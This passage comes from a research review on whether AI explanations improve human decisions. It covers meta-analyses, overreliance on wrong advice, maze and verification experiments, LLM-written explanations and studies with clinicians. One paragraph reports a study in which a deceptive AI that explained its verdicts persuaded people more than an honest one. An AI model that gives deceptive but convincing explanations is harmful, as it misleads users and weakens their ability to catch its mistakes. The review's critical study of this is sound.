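The differences between these groups are statistically significant (p = 0.02). The paper also reports p = 0.02 for the middle group, which is inconsistent with that group's interval because the interval includes zero. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. In the paper's earlier version, the high-risk experiments also had the largest effect, at 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the low-risk ones.

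Even the low-risk estimate may be too high, because Haag counted an experiment as low risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance. Without such a plan, they could have tried several analyses and reported the most favourable. When explained predictions were compared with no help, the effect was not larger in the weaker experiments. It was 0.62 in low-risk experiments and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that was not significant. Weak studies may therefore exaggerate what explanations add, but they don't account for the benefit of AI support as a whole.

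The type of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with predictions alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar examples 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactual explanations −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions was significant, but the intervals overlap widely and the three types did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). In the earlier version, feature attributions had the smallest effect of the three.

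The categories are also broad. Haag grouped the anchors from Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the prediction, although anchors list features that keep it the same. Most of the experiments used post hoc explanations, so the results provide little evidence about the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

### Comparing teams with the better partner

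*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses a harder test, complementary performance, which requires a human-AI team to do better than whichever partner is better alone. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, but did not have to include explanations.

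On the measures used in the experiments, teams of people and AI did better on average than people alone (effect size 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (effect size 0.23, interval 0.07 to 0.39). The results varied widely, with an I² of 97.7 percent for the second comparison. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps.

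The effect of combining a person with an AI depended on which was better at the task alone. Together they performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, less than the 73 percent they would have scored by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

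They also compared the 142 results in which the AI gave an explanation with the 228 in which it did not:

| Team compared with | With explanation (95% interval) | Without explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Better of person and AI | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Neither difference was significant, and showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. The researchers suggest that the field could put less emphasis on explanations and study how people and AI divide the work.

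The table is a weaker test of explanations than Haag's analysis, which compared groups within the same experiment that did the same task with the same AI. Many of the table's results with and without explanations come from different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a benefit. The intervals are also compatible with a gain of 0.09. The table therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

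A newer analysis by the same researchers found that, unlike in their earlier one, the gain from teaming people with AI over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and read experiments on generative AI, such as language models, and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35.

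This result does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. The experiments with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and say controlled experiments would be needed to establish any causal effect. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. They also excluded simple predictive models, so their evidence comes from different systems than much of Haag's.

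Explanations from generative AI might still help people make better decisions. Unlike a list of feature weights, a language model's explanation of a diagnosis can include a fact about the disease that the reader didn't know.

### Experiments with clear gains

The average gain is small, but some of the experiments included in it found much larger gains. In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists' balanced accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with a heat map than with the model's score alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants also did somewhat better when the AI showed them plates of food it had classed as similar to the one they were judging.

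In both cases, the explanation pointed to something people could check, either the marked part of the lung or the photographs of food. The anchors in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment gave people less to check. They picked out features from a description participants already had, and participants couldn't tell from it what the person actually earned.

Haag offers a similar account based on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve a problem better when the form of the information suits the task. He cites an experiment by Herm with medical images. Participants used less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why the model had reached a particular result than with explanations of how the whole model worked or what would change its output. In an experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, however, explanations sometimes led to worse decisions. Participants decided whether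 to invest in borrowers who might not repay. Feature attributions changed how much weight participants gave to different facts about a borrower, and those who saw them sometimes decided worse than those who saw only predictions.

Neither account is well tested. Haag's meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task, and researchers can easily find a reason why an explanation suited a task once they know the result. In a better test, researchers would predict which explanations will help, then try them on the same task with the same AI.

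### How far the results apply

Crowd workers have little reason to study an explanation carefully. Half of Alufaisan and colleagues' participants finished 60 cases in 18 minutes or less, or about 18 seconds per case. Asked how they had made their decisions, 69 of the 300 left the answer blank or wrote something uninterpretable, and this group's accuracy was close to guessing. Participants who ignore explanations lower the average effect because they can't benefit from them. But if a quarter of all participants had ignored the explanations, an average effect of 0.09 would mean only about 0.12 among the rest.

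In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between crowd workers and other people in how much AI helped them, but their 2026 analysis found that crowd workers benefited less. Both findings concern AI help in general, so it remains unclear whether explanations would help professionals more than crowd workers.

Short experiments also can't show what happens when people use a system for months. A loan officer might learn from the explanations which applications the model handles badly, or she might stop reading the explanations after a week. Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after making a decision, as training for the next one, so his estimate does not cover that kind of training.

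In about two-thirds of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024, the AI performed better than the person. People can then do well by following the AI without an explanation. Explanations might be more useful to people who know more than the AI and need to decide when to overrule it. The researchers suspected that the effect of explanations depended on such conditions, but they had too few experiments to test this.

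Haag also combined experiments whose control groups saw only the AI's predictions with experiments whose control groups also saw the AI's confidence. The second kind is a stricter comparison, but his average does not give a separate result for each.

Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment was also too small to reliably detect a small effect. It had 50 people in each group, and would have needed about 1,900 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. A single experiment of that size that finds no significant difference therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a small effect exists. Haag's combined estimate is more informative. The upper end of its interval is 0.16, or fewer than two extra correct decisions in every 100 if scores vary as they did in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment. This bound applies to the average effect across experiments like these, so a particular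 explanation could still help more on a particular task.

Even one extra correct decision in 100 could be worthwhile, since a hospital that reads 100,000 images a year would make 1,000 more correct decisions. Explanations also did not noticeably slow down participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' study. But the results of Haag's low-risk experiments are also compatible with no gain, so a hospital could not count on this benefit without testing the system.

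Explanations can also help in some cases and hurt in others, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people decide correctly in 72 of those 80 cases and in 8 of the 20 where the AI is wrong. With explanations, they follow the AI more often and decide correctly in 76 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20. Their accuracy is 80 percent both times, but with explanations they catch half as many of the AI's mistakes.

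## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The accuracy of people's decisions depends on how often the AI is right, and on how often they follow its right and wrong advice. For yes-or-no questions, the relation is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the rate at which people follow right advice, and b is the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The last bracket is 1 − b because anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one.

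Suppose the AI is right in 80 percent of cases, and people follow 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The table adds two hypothetical explanations, each of which raises their accuracy to 0.83.

| | a | b | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
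| Explanation that increases deference | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Explanation that improves judgement | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

An explanation can raise the accuracy of people's decisions in two ways. It can help them recognise wrong advice, or it can just make them follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. In the second case, accuracy rises because the AI is usually right, but people catch fewer of its mistakes. Overall accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

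The difference matters if the AI gets worse. Suppose a new scanner lowers its accuracy to 50 percent and people follow it as often as before. They will be right 65 percent of the time with the first explanation, the same as with no explanation, and 72.5 percent of the time with the second.

### Measuring right and wrong advice separately

Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations didn't improve overall accuracy, also measured what happened when the AI was wrong. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, in which they judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered questions from the law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews. For the review tasks, the researchers paid a small amount for each correct decision and a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent, which nobody could reach by always following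 the AI.

On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong, than people who saw only its confidence. These effects largely cancelled out. For the law questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same concise style. So when the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent case for it.

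The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw the highlighted words that supported its verdict did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people working alone found easy. The researchers suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, noticed these obvious mistakes and then relied on the AI less. Each set of 50 reviews contained only eight AI mistakes, so a few unusual reviews could have produced the difference between the two tasks.

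### The cost of checking

A person can avoid overrelying on an AI by solving the problem herself or checking the AI's reasons, but both take effort, and accepting the answer takes almost none. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading a rationale for a law question takes about as much effort as reading the question. Their theory predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

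In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the highlighted path followed wrong advice less often and were more accurate overall. The researchers had registered the prediction about overreliance, but they had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance.

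Another group received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who saw no explanation.

Another group saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody in this group followed wrong advice. The group had only 15 people, and a real system that could detect its own illegal path could avoid recommending that exit. Still, the result suggests that people will reject advice when they know it is wrong.

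In a fourth experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and they relied less on wrong advice when the payment was higher. This gives some reason to expect professionals, whose mistakes have serious consequences, to check advice more carefully than crowd workers do. But professionals also have less time, and a radiologist with ten seconds per image may accept an answer she would check if she had a minute.

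### A maze, a cited source and a risk score

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an unfaithful explanation can still help someone verify the answer.

One paper classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

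This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after they knew the results. They also looked only for complementary performance, which leaves out smaller benefits. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment did better with a heat map than with a score alone, although a heat map cannot prove that a lesion is there. Fok and Weld can account for this because they treat verification as a matter of degree, and expect that highlighting 90 percent of the path through a maze would still help. But this makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any useful explanation makes checking a little easier. A stronger test would measure how long people need to check each kind of explanation, then predict which ones will help.

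The maze is their clearest example. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can quickly check whether a highlighted path crosses a wall. If the path reaches the exit without crossing one, the exit is right, but if it does cross one, the exit may still be right because another path could lead there. Vasconcelos's participants didn't have this problem, because the AI's path crossed a wall only when its answer was wrong.

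A small change to the question makes verification much harder. Suppose there are three exits and the person has to say which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show how far away the others are. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest paths to all three would solve the problem, but the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

Cited sources can also let people check an AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, reading that sentence is enough to tell whether the answer is right. Highlighted text in a film review doesn't establish whether the review is positive, because the AI might highlight praise for the special effects in the first line when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

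Even with factual questions, people can misjudge what a source supports. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found many cases in which people accepted the AI's response because it seemed plausible, although neither the response nor the accompanying passage answered the question, such as one asking for the patron saint of adoptive parents. The same questions tended to mislead people however the researchers presented the explanation. A citation therefore helps only readers who check that the passage answers their question, and it helps them little if the source itself is wrong.

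A risk score is much harder to verify than either. With an explanation like the CORELS list, a judge can check a defendant's prior offences against his record. But even a correct record can't show whether he will be arrested again, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, an AI can be wrong for reasons that seem sensible. Second, it can be right for bad reasons, and someone who notices the bad reasons may reject a right answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation has saved her no time.

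Chance also makes overreliance difficult to measure. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and overrelied on it in the second, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person can know at the time. On this view, people who follow wrong advice in studies of reoffending or credit have not always judged badly. The usual measure is fairer in the maze experiments because participants could have detected every error in the AI's advice.

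### Making people answer first

Advice can influence people before they have thought about the problem, and an explanation may then serve mainly to confirm it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca's group tested ways to prevent this, called cognitive forcing functions. These include asking people for a first answer without the AI and delaying its advice, the two measures that Hatherley and colleagues suggest. Cognitive forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation.

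People also trusted and liked the systems less when the design made them think harder. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these designs reduced reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice.

If an AI is right 80 percent of the time, a one-point drop in how often people follow its right advice cancels the gain from a four-point drop in how often they follow its wrong advice. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the same one-point drop cancels the gain from a 19-point drop. Making doctors more sceptical of a very accurate system could therefore make their decisions worse on average, though a hospital might accept this if the errors they caught were much more serious than the ones they caused.

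In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that in many fields, rejecting right advice is now a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice. It describes a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for an AI. Radiologists who worked with the AI did worse than the AI alone. The article suggests that people underestimate how accurate such systems are and want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for. This argument is strongest where the AI's accuracy is known and stable. A hospital that has just changed its scanner has more reason to worry about doctors following the AI too readily, because the AI may be less accurate on the new scans.

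### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller proposes a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most systems recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. A system built on what he calls evaluative AI would instead give evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, could ask what in the patient's record supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then do the same for heart failure. Feature attributions and similar past cases could supply some of the evidence. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when an organisation makes decisions on a large scale.

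Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a piece of evidence e gives to a hypothesis h is:

weight = log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not h) ]

Suppose 60 percent of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 15 percent of the other patients a doctor sees. The ratio is four, so its logarithm, the weight, is positive and the fever counts in favour of pneumonia. A symptom four times as common among the other patients would have an equally large but negative weight.

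On the tasks in the experiment, people who received evidence in this form made more accurate decisions overall than people who received a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, but were slightly more likely than people who received a recommendation to miss out on the AI's help when it was right. The net effect on accuracy could be different with a more accurate AI.

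Bansal's team had already tried something similar in one version of their review task, where the AI highlighted the words that supported each verdict, not just the one it recommended. In a pilot study, people accepted wrong advice less often with this version than when the AI highlighted only one side, but it also helped them less when the AI was right. The team then built a version that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

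One possible reason is that people who recognize wrong advice may still not know the right answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but they can always tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they reject its advice and answer for themselves, so Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent, while Blake reaches only 55 percent.

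*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave some people two explanations, one about the content of an item and one about its social context. When the two agreed, people judged more accurately whether the item was misinformation. When the explanations conflicted, accuracy did not improve significantly, yet people considered the pair more useful than a single explanation. Most people kept their first answer, whatever explanations they saw.

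Weighing evidence also takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends evaluative AI for important decisions made by experts who have time to explore the options. That might include a specialist planning a patient's treatment, but not someone who spends ten seconds on each X-ray.

A simpler redesign is to tell people in advance where the AI tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people who looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. Descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases could raise accuracy by helping people spot its failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. In the formula, the first effect lowers b and the second raises a. The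 descriptions come from testing the model, so the result supports the critics who want validation in place of explanations, though someone has to find the AI's weak spots before they can be described.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Earlier research suggested that the quality of an explanation might matter less than the advice itself. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) measured how AI advice changed people's beliefs about health-related statements. Advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs as much as advice with no explanation. More plausible explanations had a larger effect on average, but the difference was much smaller than the effect of receiving any advice at all.

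In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people found a deceptive AI that explained its verdicts more convincing than an honest one. According to the abstract, a habit of careful reflection did not necessarily protect them. They found explanations less credible when the stated reason had no logical bearing on the verdict. Readers can therefore catch some bad arguments without knowing the facts, but checking the logic would not help them catch a valid argument from a false premise.

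In these studies, explanations could lead people to accept something false. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) examined the opposite risk, that a wrong explanation might make correct advice less useful. The study asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six images without help, then 12 in one of four conditions, then six more without help. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations, which were at most three sentences long. The AI's answer was always right, but the incorrect explanations used features visible in the picture to describe the wrong style.

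| Condition | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI answer alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

During the main task, people who saw incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people who saw correct ones, but not significantly worse than people who saw only the answer. The AI was always right, so every mistake in the last three rows meant that someone had rejected right advice. Incorrect explanations apparently led some people to do this, which is the second problem Fok and Weld describe. The experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people reject wrong advice, because the AI never gave any.

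The results don't establish the abstract's further claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task once the AI was gone. The group given incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower afterwards than any other group. It had improved by 11.2 percentage points since the first test, compared with 13.7 points for the group given correct explanations. Most of the nine-point gap between these two groups in the final test already existed before anyone saw the AI's answers.

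There is slightly better evidence that incorrect explanations affected what people understood. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for those who had seen only the AI's answers. This difference was significant, but the difference between the groups with incorrect and correct explanations was not. A language model graded the descriptions, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human raters.

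*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that people became worse at doing the task alone. It also describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at classifying birds, particularly non-experts. The paper points out that such experiments measure how accurate people are when working with an AI, not whether they understand the model. People may do worse because the explanation misinformed them, or because its obvious flaws made them distrust the AI when it was right.

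Practice with a language model doesn't necessarily make people better at recognising falsehoods on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false before, during and after conversations with a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot consistently corrected their mistaken beliefs during the conversations, but their accuracy on new items without its help declined steadily. But in the architecture experiment, everyone who had received the AI's answers improved. Art Deco buildings share recurring features, whereas learning why one claim is false may not help people judge an unrelated one.

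## What studies of clinicians have found

Explanations might help doctors more than they help crowd workers judging reviews or mazes, because doctors know more and have more at stake. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. X-rays were the most common images, and Grad-CAM heat maps were the most common explanations.

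Nearly two-thirds of these studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the smallest involved only one. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, because a few unusual doctors could have determined the result.

They then counted how often the researchers reported a benefit:

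| What researchers measured | Studies that measured it | Studies reporting a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding of the AI's output | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 68% |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 33% |

The first three rows are the most favourable, and they come largely from questionnaires. The fourth row looks almost as good, but it includes studies that compared explained AI with no AI. One benefit included in that row is a rise in neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, nearly all of which came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation.

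Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, including studies of treatment, triage and paperwork. Explanations or displays of uncertainty were prominent in 53 of them. In 38 of these, researchers reported that the features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, including some of the same studies, they found that the format mattered, and that some formats increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. These counts weight small and large studies equally and don't show how big the benefits were, so the individual experiments are more informative.

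### Neurosurgeons and geneticists

Jin and colleagues ran the experiment with neurosurgeons, and Ud Din and colleagues consider it one of the eight with a low risk of bias. The 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the map added.

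The gain of 0.8 percentage points after surgeons saw the maps was not statistically significant. With 35 surgeons each reading 25 scans, it amounts to about seven more correct answers out of 875. Some surgeons changed their answers after seeing the maps, but 31 percent of these changes were wrong. Because the maps came last, any benefit from practice or another look at the scans would have made them seem more useful than they were.

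Surgeons who saw the prediction were already wrong on only about three scans in 25, so the map could not improve their accuracy much. Medical geneticists had more room to improve in an experiment reported in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025). Geneticists diagnose some rare inherited conditions partly from a patient's face. The researchers showed 31 geneticists photographs of 18 children, who either had one of five genetic syndromes or were unaffected. They chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about one in three.

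Each geneticist diagnosed every child twice, first alone and then with the AI's help. For the second diagnosis, 18 geneticists saw only the AI's probability for each syndrome. The other 13 also saw a saliency map and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed. The table shows how much accuracy changed between the first and second diagnosis, in percentage points.

| Photographs | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
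|---|---|---|
| All | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| AI was right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| AI was wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |

Wrong predictions did almost the same damage in both groups, so the explanations gave the geneticists little or no protection. But the experiment had so few participants that it could have detected only a large difference between the groups.

The explanations may have affected confidence more than decisions. When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale among geneticists who saw explanations, and by 0.06 among those who didn't. Sümer and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people more critical of wrong predictions. But geneticists who saw explanations still moved from right to wrong answers about as often as those who didn't.

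One photograph showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave a probability of 89.5 percent to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The saliency map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. Accuracy on this photograph fell further in the group with explanations than in the group without. An expert on the research team thought that many geneticists would not know about the eyebrow shape and that the highlighting might have distracted them.

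The geneticists mostly disliked the saliency maps, rating them −0.44 on average on a scale from −2 to +2. More than a third of the ratings were the lowest possible. The geneticists rated the AI's probabilities positively. Ud Din and colleagues list this experiment as one in which clinicians were highly satisfied with saliency-based explanations, which contradicts the ratings reported in the experiment's own paper.

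### Dermatologists and radiologists

Explanations seemed to help in an experiment by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Their AI had learned from images on which dermatologists had marked the features they use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. It could therefore name the features that supported its diagnosis of each new image and outline where they appeared.

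In one study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of which showed melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 percent when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same.

When a dermatologist judges eight melanomas and eight moles, one more correct answer raises their balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. The average gain of 2.8 points is therefore less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. Something minor could have produced a gain that small, so the experiment's design matters.

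Every dermatologist first saw the images with plain diagnoses, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. No group saw the plain diagnoses twice, so the experiment can't show how much people would have improved without explanations. Chanda and colleagues argue that the dermatologists would hardly have remembered the images, citing research in which radiologists were poor at recognising scans they had seen before. This makes memory a less likely cause of any improvement, but the dermatologists could also have become used to the task or paid more attention the second time. The researchers acknowledge that differences in diligence could have affected the result.

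The numbers of dermatologists who improved and got worse are also inconclusive. If each of the 54 scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would still occur about 8 percent of the time. The researchers' own test is more sensitive because it accounts for how much each score changed. But neither calculation can separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing them second. The researchers could have separated the two by giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first.

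One group took part in the experiment online while software tracked their eyes through a webcam, and their accuracy rose from 77.8 to 81.0 percent. Another 25 dermatologists wore an eye-tracking device on site. Their accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The two gains are similar in size, so the second result is better read as an imprecise estimate than as evidence against the first.

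In an earlier experiment by the same group, explanations brought a smaller gain that was not significant. Chanda and colleagues give several possible reasons. The earlier AI was less accurate, and it showed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, while the new one showed only its highest-confidence explanation. Participants in the earlier experiment also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image.

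Senoner and colleagues' experiment with radiologists provides stronger evidence that explanations can help, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to separate groups. Practice and memory therefore can't account for the 4.7-point difference in balanced accuracy between radiologists who saw heat maps and those who saw only the AI's score. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the researchers also reported that radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, which few other experiments have produced.

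Even this gain is small for each radiologist. Only seven of the 50 X-rays showed lesions, so finding one more lesion adds about seven points to a radiologist's balanced accuracy, while correctly identifying one more clear X-ray adds just over one. A gain of 4.7 points could mean that every three radiologists found two more lesions between them, or that each radiologist raised four fewer false alarms. These improvements would benefit patients in very different ways, but they raise balanced accuracy by about the same amount.

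### When the AI is wrong

Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer when the AI is wrong. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In the study with mixed results, by Gallée and colleagues, explanations made six clinicians more confident in both the AI's correct and incorrect predictions.

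In one of the two studies that reported harm, Bergomi and colleagues had ten clinicians use an AI that predicted whether patients needed to be hospitalized. The clinicians followed the AI 86 percent of the time across several types of explanation, often even in cases that the researchers had included because the AI was wrong about them. In the other, an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, more detailed explanations made breast cancer diagnoses less accurate.

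Ud Din and colleagues left a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues out of their count because people, not an algorithm, had designed its explanations. In the experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Those who saw heat maps followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw none, and adding numbers to the heat maps didn't help. Because no algorithm produced the explanations, faults in a saliency method can't explain this result.

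An explanation can help a doctor notice unsafe AI advice only if the doctor looks at it. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements as the physicians considered safe and unsafe advice from an AI. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment looked more closely at images when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it explained its diagnosis. Without explanations, their eyes came to rest about 20 times on an image when they disagreed and 14 times when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 23 and 17. But a doctor won't notice a disagreement if she has no opinion of her own or drops it as soon as she sees the AI's answer.

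Strong and colleagues describe an experiment with more encouraging results. Researchers deliberately varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, a score that combines the two, like overall accuracy, can rise even if clinicians catch no more of the AI's mistakes.

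The evidence remains thin partly because of what researchers measure. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians how much they trusted the AI, and only six checked whether clinicians relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Similar cases, familiar concepts and different layouts

Saliency maps may be the wrong kind of explanation for doctors. Ud Din and colleagues report better results for explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases, and for those that use medical concepts. They suggest that examples work because they require doctors to compare alternatives, whereas doctors can look at a saliency map passively.

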